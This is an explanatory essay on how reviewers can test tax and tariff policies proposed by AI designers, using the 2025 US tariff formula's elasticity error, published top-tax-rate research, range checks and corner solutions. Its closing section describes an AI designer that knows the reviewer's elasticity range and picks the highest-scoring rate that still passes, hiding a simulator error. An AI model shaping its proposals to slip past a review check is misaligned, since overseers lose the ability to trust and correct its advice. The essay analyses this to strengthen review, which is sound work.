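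The formula also wrongly assumes that each additional point of tariff removes the same amount of imports. With the corrected pass-through, a 46 percent tariff would cut imports from Vietnam by 174 percent, which is impossible.

A more realistic assumption is that each further 1 percent rise in price removes about 4 percent of the imports that remain. Trade with Vietnam would balance if imports fell to 9.6 percent of their 2024 level. For that to happen, prices would have to rise by about 80 percent, which would take a tariff of about 84 percent at a pass-through of 0.945. Half of that is 42 percent, which is not far from the rate the government announced.

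The office's pass-through of 0.25 would have given 159 percent in the same calculation, so this does not vindicate the office. The pass-through error still inflates the result almost fourfold, but in Vietnam's case the linear formula introduces a large error in the other direction. The shape of the response matters less for countries with smaller deficits. The European Union's halved rate would be about 5 percent with the linear formula and 7 percent with the other, so the 10 percent minimum would apply either way. A reviewer who finds one wrong elasticity should therefore be cautious about stating the correct rate, especially when the policy is far from anything in the data.

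### How the reviewers could find the error so quickly

Corinth and Veuger found the error in two days because the office had published its formula with a value for each elasticity and named a study that anyone could read. By the time the White House disputed Corinth and Veuger's interpretation, two of the economists who wrote the study had already explained in public what they had measured.

Reviewers needed the published formula to tell which elasticity was wrong. James Surowiecki, a journalist, had worked out the basic rule from the announced rates and public trade statistics, as Fortune (2025) reported. He could do this partly because the same simple rule produced dozens of rates. But the rates depend only on the product of the two elasticities, so an ε of 4 with a pass-through of 0.25 gives the same tariffs as an ε of 1 with a pass-through of 1.

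A reviewer of an AI designer's proposal could easily be in Surowiecki's position, or a worse one. The simulator's elasticity may not be written down anywhere, let alone sourced, and there may be no author to ask. After measuring the elasticity, the reviewer would still have to work out which published estimates measure the same quantity.

The comparison also could not show why the office used 0.25. Derek Scissors, another AEI economist, told CNBC that the government had manipulated the calculation to get high tariffs, according to Confino. Veuger thought that Trump simply likes tariffs and that the formula was a rationalization. Officials gave conflicting accounts of who had proposed the formula. If the government chose the deficit rule first and added the elasticities later, it did not rely on the 0.25 to set the rates, and correcting that figure might not have changed them.

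The government modified the tariffs on April 9, but the title of the order refers to retaliation and "alignment" by trading partners, not to an error in the formula.

Some people suspected that the formula came from a chatbot. Roberts (2025), in *Trump’s tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols. No one is sure why*, reports that the technology news site The Verge asked several chatbots for an easy way to calculate such tariffs and got similar formulas. This does not show that an AI chose the rates, because dividing the deficit by imports is about the simplest rule available and officials could have devised it themselves. Gizmodo also notes that chatbots imitate what people frequently post online.

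### Why a simple range check could have missed it

A reviewer who looked up estimates of "tariff pass-through" without checking which price each one described would have accepted both of the office's numbers. The 2021 study alone contains estimates of 0.035 for retail prices and 0.945 for import prices, and the office's 0.25 lies between them. The office's ε of 4 is within the range of the studies it cites.

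A check against a range based only on import prices would have caught the error. Gopinath and Neiman estimate a pass-through of 0.80 for the tariffs of 2018 and 2019, using different data from the earlier study, and 0.94 for those of 2025. Among the seven countries and regions with the clearest tariff increases in 2025, their preferred estimates range from 0.71 for the United Kingdom to 1.19 for the Southeast Asian group that includes Vietnam. Estimates for individual industries vary more, but their median is 0.97. Measured against the lower figure of 0.80, the office's error would be a factor of about three instead of almost four.

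The reviewer therefore has to check which price each estimate describes before comparing any numbers. If a formula multiplies two elasticities, both must refer to the same price. With the income tax, a reviewer can similarly confuse income before deductions with income after them. A designer that knew how the reviewer built the range could exploit this kind of confusion, but the tariff case shows that the same mistake can get into a policy without such a designer.

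The halving could also have misled a reviewer. Someone who knew only that the tariffs were supposed to close trade deficits might have solved the formula for the product of the elasticities at Vietnam's final rate of 46 percent, and gotten 0.904/0.46, or about 2.0. Published values of 2 to 4 for ε and 0.8 to 1 for the pass-through give products from 1.6 to 4, so the reviewer would have accepted the rate. Only a reviewer who knew that the government had first calculated 90 percent and then halved it would have found the actual product of 1, which is too low.

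## How often the check misses an error or accuses a sound policy

The error in the tariff formula stood out because the trade office had used 0.25, while estimates for import prices mostly lie between about 0.7 and 1.2. Estimates of the elasticity of taxable income vary much more. Neisser's averages for income after deductions run from 0.074 to 0.827, a factor of eleven, so a simulator's elasticity can be badly wrong and still fall within the range.

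The *power* of the range check is the probability that it flags a policy whose simulator has the wrong elasticity, and its *false alarm rate* is the probability that it flags a policy whose simulator has the right one. Nobody seems to have measured either rate for AI designers, so the rates below are calculations. They assume that a = 1.5, that g = 0, and that the designer finds the exact optimum, so the implied elasticity is the same as the simulator's.

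### An error that fits inside the range

A reviewer who uses this range accepts any top rate from about 45 to 90 percent.

Suppose a country has a top tax rate of 60 percent and a true elasticity of 0.45, which makes that rate close to optimal. The simulated taxpayers have an elasticity of 0.15, so the designer proposes a rate of 1/(1 + 1.5 × 0.15), or about 82 percent. The reviewer runs the formula backwards, gets 0.15, and finds it well inside the range of published estimates.

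Revenue is proportional to t(1 − t)^(ae), where t is the tax rate. In the simulator, the exponent is 0.225, and raising the rate from 60 to 82 percent increases revenue by 14 percent, from 0.488 to 0.558. With the true exponent of 0.675, the same change reduces revenue by 20 percent, from 0.323 to 0.258.

The check also passes a worse error, a 90 percent rate, which would lose 41 percent of the attainable revenue if the true elasticity were 0.45 and 76 percent if it were at the top of the range. Errors in the other direction again lose much less revenue.

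### What a narrower range costs

With a range starting at 0.2, the reviewer would catch the 82 percent rate. But if the true elasticity is below 0.2, the reviewer would be rejecting a sound policy. How often this happens depends on how likely elasticities below 0.2 are.

Lockwood, Sial and Weinzierl (2020), in *Designing, not Checking, for Policy Robustness*, asked nine public finance economists to assign probabilities to different ranges of the long-run elasticity in the United States. With each range reduced to a single value, their average answer was:

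| Elasticity | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 12% | 21% | 34% | 21% | 8% | 4% |

These answers can serve as estimates of the probability that each value is true. A sound simulator uses the true elasticity, so the reviewer falsely flags it whenever that elasticity is outside the published range.

Calculating the check's power requires a second assumption, about how flawed simulators go wrong. Suppose their elasticities are unrelated to the true values and fall between 0.02 and 2, with a value between 0.02 and 0.2 as likely as one between 0.2 and 2.

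| Published range | Top rates that pass | Flawed simulators flagged | Sound simulators flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.074 to 0.827 | 45% to 90% | 48% | 12% |
| 0.2 to 1 | 40% to 77% | 65% | 24% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 57% to 77% | 80% | 45% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 57% to 69% | 89% | 66% |

Using the last range instead of the first nearly doubles the power but produces more than five times as many false alarms. Lockwood and colleagues treat the last range as central because it contains the preferred estimates of several well-known surveys, but the nine economists assign it a probability of only about one in three.

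The chance that a flagged policy came from a flawed simulator also depends on how common flawed simulators are. With the range from 0.2 to 1, if one simulator in ten is flawed, only about 23 percent of flagged policies come from flawed simulators. If half are flawed, 73 percent of flagged policies do, but so do 31 percent of the policies that pass.

The check does better if the reviewer flags only rates that are too high. With a lower limit of 0.2 and no upper limit, it catches half of the flawed simulators and falsely flags 12 percent of the sound ones. It misses more errors than it would with an upper limit, but most of the additional ones do little harm. A reviewer who cannot establish g has to use this version anyway. The 12 percent figure is sensitive to the choice of limit, because one of the survey's values is exactly 0.2. Raising the limit to 0.25 would increase false alarms to 33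 percent.

All of these figures depend on flawed simulators' elasticities being more spread out than the plausible true values. Suppose each simulator's builder picks an elasticity at random from the literature, and the literature's estimates are distributed like the nine economists' beliefs. The reviewer would then flag flawed and sound simulators equally often, so a flag would carry no information. Simulated taxpayers built from language models trained on the literature may come close to this case.

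The survey also covered adjustment over at least 30 years, while most of the studies behind a published range cover only a few. Lockwood and colleagues quote a leading review that found no convincing estimates of the long-run response. A simulator that correctly included slow changes, such as people choosing different careers, could therefore produce an elasticity outside a range built from short-run studies.

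### Economists who reach very different top rates

A simulator with an ordinary elasticity can still lead to an unusual tax rate, because the rate also depends on the rest of the model. The AI Economist may be an example, since the formula worked best with an elasticity of about 3, although the measured elasticity was 0.87. Published research on top tax rates has the same problem, for reasons that are easier to follow.

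In *The Case for a Progressive Tax*, Diamond and Saez use the simple formula with an elasticity of 0.25 to get a top rate of 73 percent, which covers all taxes on an extra dollar, not only the federal income tax. They count a top earner's dollar as worth nothing and ignore saving and any effects on other people's pay. They also consider a tax system without deductions, where the elasticity might be 0.17 and the best rate 80 percent. The blog post *Saez and Diamond explain taxes in the Journal of Economic Propaganda* quotes them as saying this corresponds to a federal rate of 76 percent. A reviewer whose range of elasticities starts at 0.2 would flag the 80 percent rate.

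Kindermann and Krueger (2022), in *High Marginal Tax Rates on the Top 1 Percent?*, get higher rates from a model in which households work, save and grow old. By luck, a few households can earn extremely high wages for a while, as a successful athlete or entrepreneur might. In this model, a top rate of 87 percent raises the most revenue from the top 1 percent, and a top rate of 79 percent maximizes welfare, even though top earners' welfare counts.

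One reason is that people whose high wages may not last keep working when taxes rise, especially if they have not yet built up much wealth. Their need to make up for the lost income offsets much of the weaker incentive. In a simplified version with a flat tax and no transfers, Kindermann and Krueger show that the elasticity of earnings is

(1 − γ)/(γ + 1/χ)

Here χ describes how strongly people respond to a temporary change in pay, and γ describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. With χ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the elasticity is 0.33. With γ = 1, it is zero for any χ. A reviewer who found a large χ in the code could easily conclude that these households respond strongly to permanent taxes.

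The welfare result also depends on insurance. People in the model don't know in advance whether they will be lucky, so they benefit from a system that taxes the lucky heavily and gives the money to everyone else. Kindermann and Krueger do not claim that high rates are best in every realistic model, and they cite work by Badel, Huggett and Luo in which people can invest in their own skills. High taxes discourage this investment, so the revenue-maximizing rate in that model is about 15 percentage points lower.

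*Heterogeneity and Government Revenues* (Guner, Lopez-Daneri and Ventura, 2016) uses a model broadly similar to Kindermann and Krueger's but finds much lower rates. A marginal rate of about 42 percent on the richest 5 percent maximizes federal income tax revenue, and a rate of about 35 percent maximizes revenue from all taxes. The top earners in this model have largely permanent high productivity, so they react more to taxes than Kindermann and Krueger's top earners, who are only temporarily lucky.

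This case may be a false alarm. Guner and colleagues report that top earners in their model have an elasticity of about 0.4, an ordinary value. But a 42 percent rate implies an elasticity of 0.92, and a reviewer who knows that the goal is revenue would flag it because it falls outside the range from 0.074 to 0.827. Part of the gap arises because 42 percent is only the federal rate, and these households pay other taxes too. The simple formula also ignores saving. In the model, the 42 percent rate eventually reduces the capital stock by 9.6 percent and output by 5.9 percent, which lowers tax revenue further. The Pareto parameter for the richest 5 percent may also differ from 1.5.

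In the same model, two top rates with quite different implied elasticities can yield nearly the same revenue. Total tax revenue rises by 3.3 percent at a top rate of 42 percent and by 3.6 percent at 35 percent, where the implied elasticity is 1.24.

*Taxing Top Incomes in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2022) adds the effect of taxes on innovation. In its model, high incomes are the reward for turning research into new products and business methods, which raise everyone's income. The revenue-maximizing rate is 91 percent without this effect and 65 percent with it. The best rate for workers is only 9 percent, because they care about their wages as well as the revenue.

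Jones illustrates this with an increase in the top tax rate from 50 to 75 percent. The top rate applies to about 10 percent of national income, so the increase would raise 2.5 percent of GDP if no one changed their behavior. Giving all of it to the poorer half of the population would raise their incomes by 5 percent. But the higher rate also slows innovation, which lowers long-run GDP per person by about 7 percent and leaves the poorer half worse off.

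The 9 percent figure depends heavily on the assumptions. Other plausible values give anything from a 26 percent subsidy to a 50 percent tax, and Jones writes that he is not trying to estimate the optimal rate. The evidence on innovation is mixed. He cites one study in which individual inventors' patents respond to taxes with an elasticity of 0.6 to 0.9, and another suggesting that top taxes have little effect on who becomes an inventor.

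Lockwood and colleagues unintentionally show how the inversion can mislead. To compare an earlier version of Jones's paper with other views on the elasticity, they ran the simple formula backwards on his optimal rates, with a = 1.5, and got elasticities as high as 2.36, which corresponds to a top rate of 22 percent. Entrepreneurs in a model like this need not respond nearly that strongly, because the 2.36 also includes the harm that lost innovation does to everyone else.

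The table applies the same inversion to the main results, using a = 1.5 and g = 0 throughout.

| Study and goal | Top rate | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Jones: revenue, ignoring innovation | 91% | 0.07 |
| Kindermann and Krueger: revenue from the top 1 percent | 87% | 0.10 |
| Kindermann and Krueger: welfare | 79% | 0.18 |
| Diamond and Saez: revenue | 73% | 0.25 |
| Jones: revenue, including innovation | 65% | 0.36 |
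| Guner and colleagues: federal income tax revenue | 42% | 0.92 |
| Guner and colleagues: revenue from all taxes | 35% | 1.24 |
| Jones: workers' welfare, including innovation | 9% | 6.7 |

A reviewer using the range from 0.2 to 1 would flag five of these eight rates. The rates cannot all be right for the same country, so some of the flags may be deserved. But most of the disagreement is about how long high earnings last, whether saving matters and where new ideas come from. An AI designer's simulator also builds in assumptions about these questions, even if it just leaves them out. A flag is therefore a reason to find out what drives the rate, and an unrealistic elasticity is only one possible explanation.

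### Building the uncertainty into the tax rate

Lockwood and colleagues assign a probability to each possible elasticity and choose the policy with the highest expected welfare. They think checking a policy afterwards is the wrong approach. Economists typically calculate the best policy for one set of assumptions, repeat the calculation for a few others, and call the result robust if the answers are similar. This reassures journal referees, but it rarely changes the recommended policy, and it doesn't show how to combine the answers when they differ.

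In the running example, the elasticity is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.75, and the current top rate is 50 percent. A designer that treats the average, 0.45, as certain proposes 60 percent. With today's revenue set to 100, a 60 percent rate raises 114.1 if the elasticity is 0.15 and 93.4 if it is 0.75. A 62 percent rate raises 116.6 or 91.1. The possible gain from the higher rate is slightly larger than the possible loss, and expected revenue peaks at about 62 percent.

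The rate goes up because a high elasticity has already shrunk top incomes by the time the rate reaches 60 percent, which leaves less revenue to lose. Lockwood and colleagues show more generally that the best flat tax rate is higher than the usual formula gives if incomes tend to be low when the elasticity is high, and lower if they tend to be high.

The paper's simplest example has two kinds of workers and a flat tax. The elasticity is 0.1 with 70 percent probability and 1.1 with 30 percent probability, for an average of 0.4. The best tax rate is 42.9 percent for someone who is certain the elasticity is 0.4, and 47.2 percent for someone who accounts for the uncertainty.

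A full tax schedule for the United States, based on the nine economists' beliefs about the elasticity, has marginal rates on incomes above $100,000 about 7 percentage points higher than a schedule designed only for their average of 0.57. The expected benefit is 0.7 percent of consumption, or $138 billion a year. This assumes that the government can cover the gap from elsewhere if the elasticity turns out to be high and revenue falls short.

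If the government instead has to cut spending to balance its budget, marginal rates on high incomes are only about 5 points higher, and the benefit falls to 0.2 percent of consumption, or $37 billion. If the elasticity turns out to be very high, the policy makes people worse off than the ordinary schedule would, with the largest loss at an elasticity of 1.5.

These gains are modest compared with a policy that already uses a sensible average, but they can be much larger compared with a designer that relies on one bad estimate. In the earlier example, the designer that was certain the elasticity was 0.15 proposed 82 percent and lost 20 percent of the revenue. If it had given equal weight to 0.15 and 0.75, it would have proposed 62 percent and lost about 0.2 percent of the attainable revenue at the true elasticity of 0.45.

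Sometimes nobody can assign credible probabilities. For such cases, Lockwood and colleagues mention the economist Charles Manski's method of choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best policy in hindsight. For top-bracket revenue and elasticities from 0.074 to 0.827, this gives a rate of about 65 percent if the shortfall is measured as a share of attainable revenue. That rate loses at most 17 percent for any elasticity in the range. The range check uses the same information but accepts a 90 percent rate, which could lose 76 percent.

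Both methods still require trust in whoever supplies the probabilities or the range. The survey sampled only nine economists, and Lockwood and colleagues describe it as a pilot. They also treat the welfare weights as certain and leave out most of the ways the income distribution might change. Vairo (2025) notes that designing an income tax requires detailed knowledge of people's productivity and of how they value consumption and free time, both of which differ greatly from person to person.

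The result can even reverse depending on what is treated as uncertain. *Robust bounds on optimal tax progressivity* (Bhandari 2024) looks for a policy that still performs well if the whole assumed distribution of earning ability is wrong. This generally lowers taxes on high earners, and in special cases the top rate approaches zero.

An AI designer can average over several elasticities only if someone can adjust how responsive the simulated taxpayers are. Averaging also does not correct for a type of response the simulator leaves out, because that response is missing at every elasticity the designer tries.

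## Whether a rate at the limit is a warning sign

A designer usually searches within limits, because the law caps the tax rate or a programmer has listed the rates to try. If the score is still rising when the search reaches a limit, the designer returns that limit. Economists call this a *corner solution*. In the running example, where the simulated taxpayers have an elasticity of 0.05, the designer would choose 93 percent without a limit, so under a legal cap of 70 percent it proposes 70.

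Some sound policies end up with a rate exactly at the cap, though a reviewer may find such a rate suspicious. Its meaning can vary greatly depending on where the cap is and why it is there.

### What a rate at the cap says about the elasticity

At an ordinary optimum, the gain from a slightly higher rate exactly cancels the loss, which gave the equation 1 − g = a e t/(1 − t). At a cap, the designer stops even though a higher rate might still improve the score. The gain is therefore at least as large as the loss, and the equation becomes an inequality:

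1 − g ≥ a e t/(1 − t)

Solving for e at the cap gives

**e ≤ (1 − g)(1 − cap) / (a × cap)**

With a = 1.5 and g = 0, a rate held at a 70 percent cap implies an elasticity of at most 0.29, so the simulated taxpayers could have an elasticity of 0.05, which is far too low, or 0.25, which many economists consider realistic. A rate held at a 100 percent cap is a serious warning sign because it implies an elasticity of zero, meaning that top earners in the simulator report the same income even when they keep none of the last dollar.

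A rate at a very low cap implies almost nothing about the elasticity. If a 10 percent cap holds down the top rate, for example, that implies only that the elasticity is at most 6. In the AI Economist, Zheng and colleagues started with a 10 percent cap on the planner's rates and raised it gradually, because very high taxes early in training could have discouraged the simulated taxpayers from learning to work.

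When the designer's goal is revenue, a low cap can also prevent the range check from catching rates that are too high. If the published elasticity range starts at 0.2, only rates above 77 percent fail the check as too high, and a 70 percent cap rules those out. The cap also limits the lost revenue. If the true elasticity is 0.45, a 70 percent rate loses about 4 percent of the attainable revenue, compared with 52 percent at a 93 percent rate.

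A reviewer with access to the simulator can get a much better answer by raising the rate one point above the cap. With a simulator elasticity of 0.05, going from 70 to 71 percent raises revenue by about 1.2 percent. With an elasticity of 0.25, it raises revenue by only 0.15 percent. If s is the proportional gain in revenue divided by the change in the rate (here 0.012/0.01, or 1.2), the elasticity at g = 0 is approximately

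e = (1 − t)(1/t − s)/a

This turns the inequality back into an equation. The reviewer could also remove the cap entirely and see where the designer stops.

How to interpret a rate at the cap also depends on why the cap was set. A programmer may have picked 70 percent as a convenient end for the search, in which case a rate at the cap mainly shows that the search was too narrow. A legislature may instead have set the cap because it expects people to evade higher taxes. If the simulator leaves out evasion, the AI designer will tend to choose rates at the cap, but the cap partly makes up for that omission.

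### Goals that lead to a corner

Suppose a government has $100 million for two subsidies. Each $1,000 spent on home insulation saves three tons of carbon dioxide, and each $1,000 spent on heat pumps saves two. Moving $1,000 from heat pumps to insulation saves one more ton, no matter how much has already been moved. The government therefore saves the most carbon dioxide by spending everything on insulation, or as much as the law permits.

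This happens whenever the goal and the limits are *linear*, meaning each additional unit has the same effect as the one before. At least one best plan then lies at a *vertex*, a point where several limits meet. If both subsidies saved the same amount per dollar, every way of dividing the money would be equally good, including those at the vertices.

The rate at the limit is correct for this model, but the reviewer should ask whether savings would really rise linearly with spending. The first homeowners to apply may have the draftiest houses, so each further dollar would save less. If the simulator included this effect, the best policy would probably split the money.

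A goal that is linear in the top income tax rate t is a warning sign, because revenue is proportional to t(1 − t)^(ae), which is linear in t only when the elasticity e is zero.

### Capital taxes that stay at their upper bound

In tax theory, the best-known examples of optimal rates at a limit concern taxes on capital income, such as interest and dividends. In 1986, Christophe Chamley studied a model in which identical households plan over an infinite future and the government taxes wages and capital income. People cannot undo saving they have already done, so a tax on existing wealth does not discourage that saving. Without a limit, the government in the model would typically confiscate that wealth at the start. Chamley therefore capped the tax at 100 percent of the return on capital. He concluded that the government should tax at the cap for a while and then stop taxing capital.

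Kenneth Judd had also found a long-run rate of zero, in a model where workers save nothing and capitalists live off their wealth. Diamond and Saez explain the usual argument for this result, which is that a tax on returns compounds over time. With a 5 percent return, a 30 percent tax on that return reduces what a saved dollar is worth by about 13 percent after 10 years and 44 percent after 40, so a permanent tax distorts saving more the further ahead people save.

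Straub and Werning (2020) reexamined both models in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation* and found that the long-run rate need not be zero. The rate depends on the *intertemporal elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily people shift spending between years when the return on saving changes. In Chamley's model, the best policy always ends the capital tax eventually if this elasticity is above 1, but keeps the tax at 100 percent forever if the elasticity is below 1 and the government starts with enough debt.

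More debt requires higher taxes on wages, which makes it attractive to raise more money from capital. Since the capital tax is already at its cap, the government can raise more from it only by keeping it there longer. Straub and Werning show that the extra harm from prolonging the tax, relative to the money it raises, stays bounded however long the tax lasts. With enough debt, ending the tax is never worthwhile. The government could pay its debts without a permanent tax, but people would be worse off.

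Chamley dismissed a permanent stay at the cap as absurd, because consumption would shrink toward zero. Consumption does shrink this way in an example that Straub and Werning work out in full, but nothing in the model rules that out. Not every permanent stay at the cap requires such a decline. Benhabib and Székely, in *Optimal Positive Capital Taxes at Interior Steady States*, give a condition under which the tax stays at the cap forever while consumption, capital and work settle at positive levels. They consider the condition plausible given the distribution of wealth in the United States.

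In Judd's model, the best tax can depend heavily on a small difference in behavior. Straub and Werning calculated the best annual wealth tax for a government that cares only about workers. For scale, a 4 percent wealth tax takes all of a 4 percent return. With an intertemporal elasticity of 1, the tax settles at 5 percent of wealth. With an elasticity of 0.8, it eventually approaches 85 percent, and capital takes around 200 years to fall to its lowest sustainable level. With an elasticity above 1, the tax goes to zero, but this can take centuries.

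A capital tax rate of zero can be correct, and so can a rate at the cap. Sanchirico (2020), in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, traces the disagreement between these results to different assumptions about how saving responds to taxation, and considers the two assumptions equally plausible. Straub and Werning write that economists widely regard an intertemporal elasticity below 1 as more realistic.

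The reviewer cannot tell whether a rate at the limit is a warning sign by inverting the common formula that relates the long-run tax to the elasticity of saving. In Judd's model, this formula gives a rate of zero even when the intertemporal elasticity is below 1 and the true long-run rate is high. One reason is that it assumes the economy settles at an ordinary steady state, which does not happen in this case. The formula also depends on how people change their saving today when they expect different returns in the future, and an estimate of how reported income responded to a past reform does not measure this.

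A rate at the limit can be correct for the model and still be bad advice. Diamond and Saez doubt that families plan rationally across generations, since the default settings of an employer's retirement plan can change how much people save. They also point out that a heavy tax on existing wealth discourages saving unless people believe the government will not repeat it.

### The zero rate on the highest earner

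At the other end of the permitted range, a top rate of zero can also be optimal. Efraim Sadka and Jesus Seade showed in the 1970s that the tax rate on the highest earner's last dollar should be zero.

Suppose the highest earner makes exactly $10 million and would pay 60 percent of any further dollar in tax. If the government stops taxing income above $10 million, it loses nothing, because nobody earns more than that. The highest earner may then earn more and be better off.

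The formula for the top rate gives the same answer. As the threshold of the top bracket, b, approaches the highest income, the average income above the threshold, z, approaches b. The Pareto parameter a = z/(z − b) then grows without limit, and the best rate falls to zero.

This happens only extremely close to the top. Saez found that in American wage data for 1992 and 1993, people above a threshold of $30 million still earned about twice the threshold on average. Diamond and Saez found that among the 400 Americans with the highest incomes in 2007, the lowest income was $138.8 million and the average was $344.8 million, so a was 1.67. With an elasticity of 0.25, the revenue-maximizing rate for these 400 people alone would be about 70 percent.

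The result also requires the government to know the highest income in advance. Diamond and Saez show that if top incomes are instead random draws from a Pareto distribution, the ordinary formula still gives the best rate.

A simulator can make the zero rate look more important than it is, because its population is small and its richest member may be the same in every run. The trading world of Zheng and colleagues has four or ten taxpayers with fixed building skills. Their planner could not move the bracket thresholds. A planner with that power might put a threshold just below the richest taxpayer's income and set the rate above it close to zero, which could be optimal for ten simulated people but useless for a country.

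The zero top rate also differs from a rate held at a cap, because zero would still be the best rate to set on the highest earner if the limit were removed and the government could set negative rates.

### Errors that push a rate to the limit

In the running example, the designer sets the rate at the cap whenever the cap is below 93 percent, because the simulated taxpayers barely respond to taxes. A simulator can also produce a rate at the limit when its taxpayers respond realistically to current taxes.

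Suppose the true elasticity is 0.45 and a government has data only for top rates between 40 and 55 percent. A statistical model fitted to that data predicts top incomes correctly within the range, but gives the same prediction for every rate above 55 percent as it does for 55 percent. Models built from decision trees typically behave this way outside their data. Because predicted income stops falling above 55 percent, predicted revenue rises in a straight line with the rate, and the designer chooses the highest rate allowed.

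Today's revenue, at a 50 percent rate, is set to 100. With a cap of 80 percent, the model predicts revenue of 149, but actual revenue would be 86. A reviewer who measured the simulator's elasticity would find the correct value of 0.45 around a 50 percent rate, but zero at 80 percent.

The distance between the cap and past policy therefore matters. A cap of 55 percent would have kept this designer within the range of the data, and its choice of the capped rate would have been sound, because the true best rate is about 60 percent.

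A simulator that covers too short a period can cause the same problem. In Chamley's model, the best capital tax may start with many years at the cap. A designer that tests taxes over only ten simulated years could miss most of the harm from reduced saving and recommend keeping the rate at the cap permanently.

A designer can also reach a limit because its goal leaves something out. Suppose it divides a tax authority's budget between audits and a telephone helpline, and its score counts only revenue. If audits bring in more money per dollar, the helpline gets the legal minimum, whatever its value to callers. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves more generally that when optimization settles on a final state, everything the score omits is at its minimum, because otherwise moving resources away from it would raise the score. The paper notes that such a state is not necessarily bad.

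In the helpline example, comparing elasticities would not reveal the problem if the simulated taxpayers responded to audits exactly as real ones do. But a helpline budget at its minimum might lead the reviewer to ask what the score left out.

### How much a corner should change the reviewer's mind

A rate at the limit, or corner, can have sound or unsound causes, so the reviewer needs to know how much more common corners are among exploited policies than among others. The reviewer can then use Bayes' rule to update the probability that a policy is exploited after seeing a corner. The numbers in this example are invented, since nobody seems to have measured how often AI designers propose corners.

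Suppose 10 percent of proposals exploit an error in the simulator. Half of the exploited policies are at a limit, compared with 20 percent of the sound ones. Among 1,000 proposals, 100 are exploited and 50 of those are at a limit. Of the 900 sound proposals, 180 are at a limit. The probability that a policy at a limit is exploited is therefore

50/(50 + 180) = 22 percent

Of the remaining 770 proposals, 50 are exploited, or about 6 percent. A rate at its limit roughly doubles the probability that a policy is exploited, but most policies with such a rate are still sound. The absence of one is little reassurance, because half of the exploited policies have no rate at a limit.

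How often corners occur should depend on the cap. The table illustrates this with the nine economists' beliefs and the flawed simulators from the earlier false-alarm calculation. The designer maximizes revenue, a is 1.5, and one simulator in ten is flawed.

| Cap | Flawed simulators that lead to the cap | Sound simulators that lead to the cap | Chance that a policy at the cap comes from a flawed simulator |
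|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 0% | 100% |
| 80% | 46% | 12% | 30% |
| 70% | 58% | 33% | 16% |
| 60% | 67% | 67% | 10% |
| 50% | 76% | 67% | 11% |

If the AI chooses a rate at a limit of 60 percent, this reviewer's estimate of the chance of a flaw stays at 10 percent. If it chooses a rate at a limit of 80 percent, the estimate triples. At 90 percent, the reviewer becomes certain there is a flaw, but only because the calculation reduces the economists' beliefs to six values, the lowest of which is 0.1. In reality, a sound simulator could occasionally lead to a 90 percent rate.

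A reviewer who looks at many rates at once will find more of them at a limit by chance. Suppose a schedule has seven independent brackets, and each rate has a 20 percent chance of being at a limit if the policy is sound and 50 percent if it is exploited. Then 79 percent of sound schedules and 99 percent of exploited ones would have at least one rate at a limit. Finding one would raise a prior probability of exploitation of 10 percent to only 12 percent. Real brackets are not independent, but the reviewer should still decide in advance which rates matter.

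A top rate held at a 90 percent cap implies an elasticity of at most 0.07, which is below most published ranges. The reviewer should not count the rate being at its cap and the failed range check as two separate warning signs, because both follow from the same 90 percent rate.

### How a corner can disappear while the error remains

Some ordinary design choices move a proposed rate away from the limit without making the simulated taxpayers any more realistic.

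Publishing an average can hide the fact that a designer usually chooses the highest rate allowed. Suppose a designer chooses with some randomness, and its simulator has an elasticity of 0.05 and a cap of 90 percent. It picks 90 percent in seven runs out of ten, and lower rates averaging 60 percent in the other three. The average is 81 percent, which looks like an ordinary optimum. Random departures from the cap can only lower the average, whereas departures from a best rate well inside the limits go in both directions and tend to cancel out.

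The tax schedules that Zheng and colleagues published are averages of this kind, taken over many simulated episodes and shown with their standard deviations. The standard deviations are useful, but the reviewer also needs to know how often each rate was at its limit to recognize a corner solution.

A coarse list of permitted rates can also hide a corner. Suppose the legal maximum is 88 percent and the designer can choose only multiples of five, as in the AI Economist. The highest rate it can propose is 85 percent, so a reviewer who looks only for rates equal to 88 percent will miss the corner. The reviewer should treat the highest available rate as the cap and allow for the gaps between rates when bounding the elasticity. If 85 percent raises more revenue than 80 percent, the elasticity is at most about 0.14, slightly above the 0.12 that the inequality gives at 85 percent.

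Designers' instructions may also include a penalty for extreme policies. Suppose the running example has no legal cap, and revenue at today's 50 percent rate is set to 100. The score is simulated revenue minus a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from today's rate. The penalty is 3 points for a rate 10 percentage points away and 12 points for a rate 20 points away. The designer then proposes about 75 percent instead of 93. The elasticity implied by that rate is 0.22, which is inside a published range that starts at 0.2, although the simulator elasticity is still 0.05.

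The penalty helps here, because actual revenue would be 94 at a 75 percent rate, compared with 49 at 93 percent. But it also hides the error, as a designer could do deliberately by choosing a rate further from the limit. With the correct elasticity of 0.45, the same penalty would lead to a rate of about 55 percent and revenue of 102.

The reviewer can expose the error by leaving out the penalty and raising the rate by one more point. At 75 percent, simulated revenue still rises by about 1 percent per point, and the formula gives an e of 0.05.

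## What a designer who knows the check could hide

A simulator's error can fall within the published range by chance. A designer that knows the range and prefers to pass can also bring this about by searching for the policy with the largest simulated benefit that still passes the check.

If a designer's score falls whenever a reviewer rejects its proposal, ordinary optimization will push it toward proposals that pass, even without malice. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI designers do this with a range check, so the losses below are calculations and the experiments come from related fields. Unless otherwise stated, the calculations use the running example (a true elasticity of 0.45, a simulator elasticity of 0.05, a = 1.5 and a goal of raising revenue).

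### Stepping back inside the range

The designer wants to propose 93 percent, but that rate implies an elasticity of 0.05, which is below even the most permissive range. A rate of 88 percent implies 0.09, which falls within a range that starts at 0.074. Because simulated revenue is nearly flat around its peak, moving from 93 to 88 percent lowers it by only about 1.5 percent. Actual revenue would still be about 35 percent below its maximum, compared with 52 percent below at the 93 percent rate.

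The designer could go slightly higher than 88 percent and still pass. The table shows the highest rate that passes for different lower limits.

| Bottom of the range | Highest rate that passes | Simulated revenue given up | Actual revenue below its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 93% | 0% | 52% |
| 0.074 | 90% | 0.6% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 77% | 10% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 69% | 17% | 3% |

The check therefore reduces the damage even when the designer knows exactly how it works. A limit of 0.2 removes more than three quarters of the loss, while a limit of 0.074 removes only about a fifth. A stricter limit also causes more false alarms.

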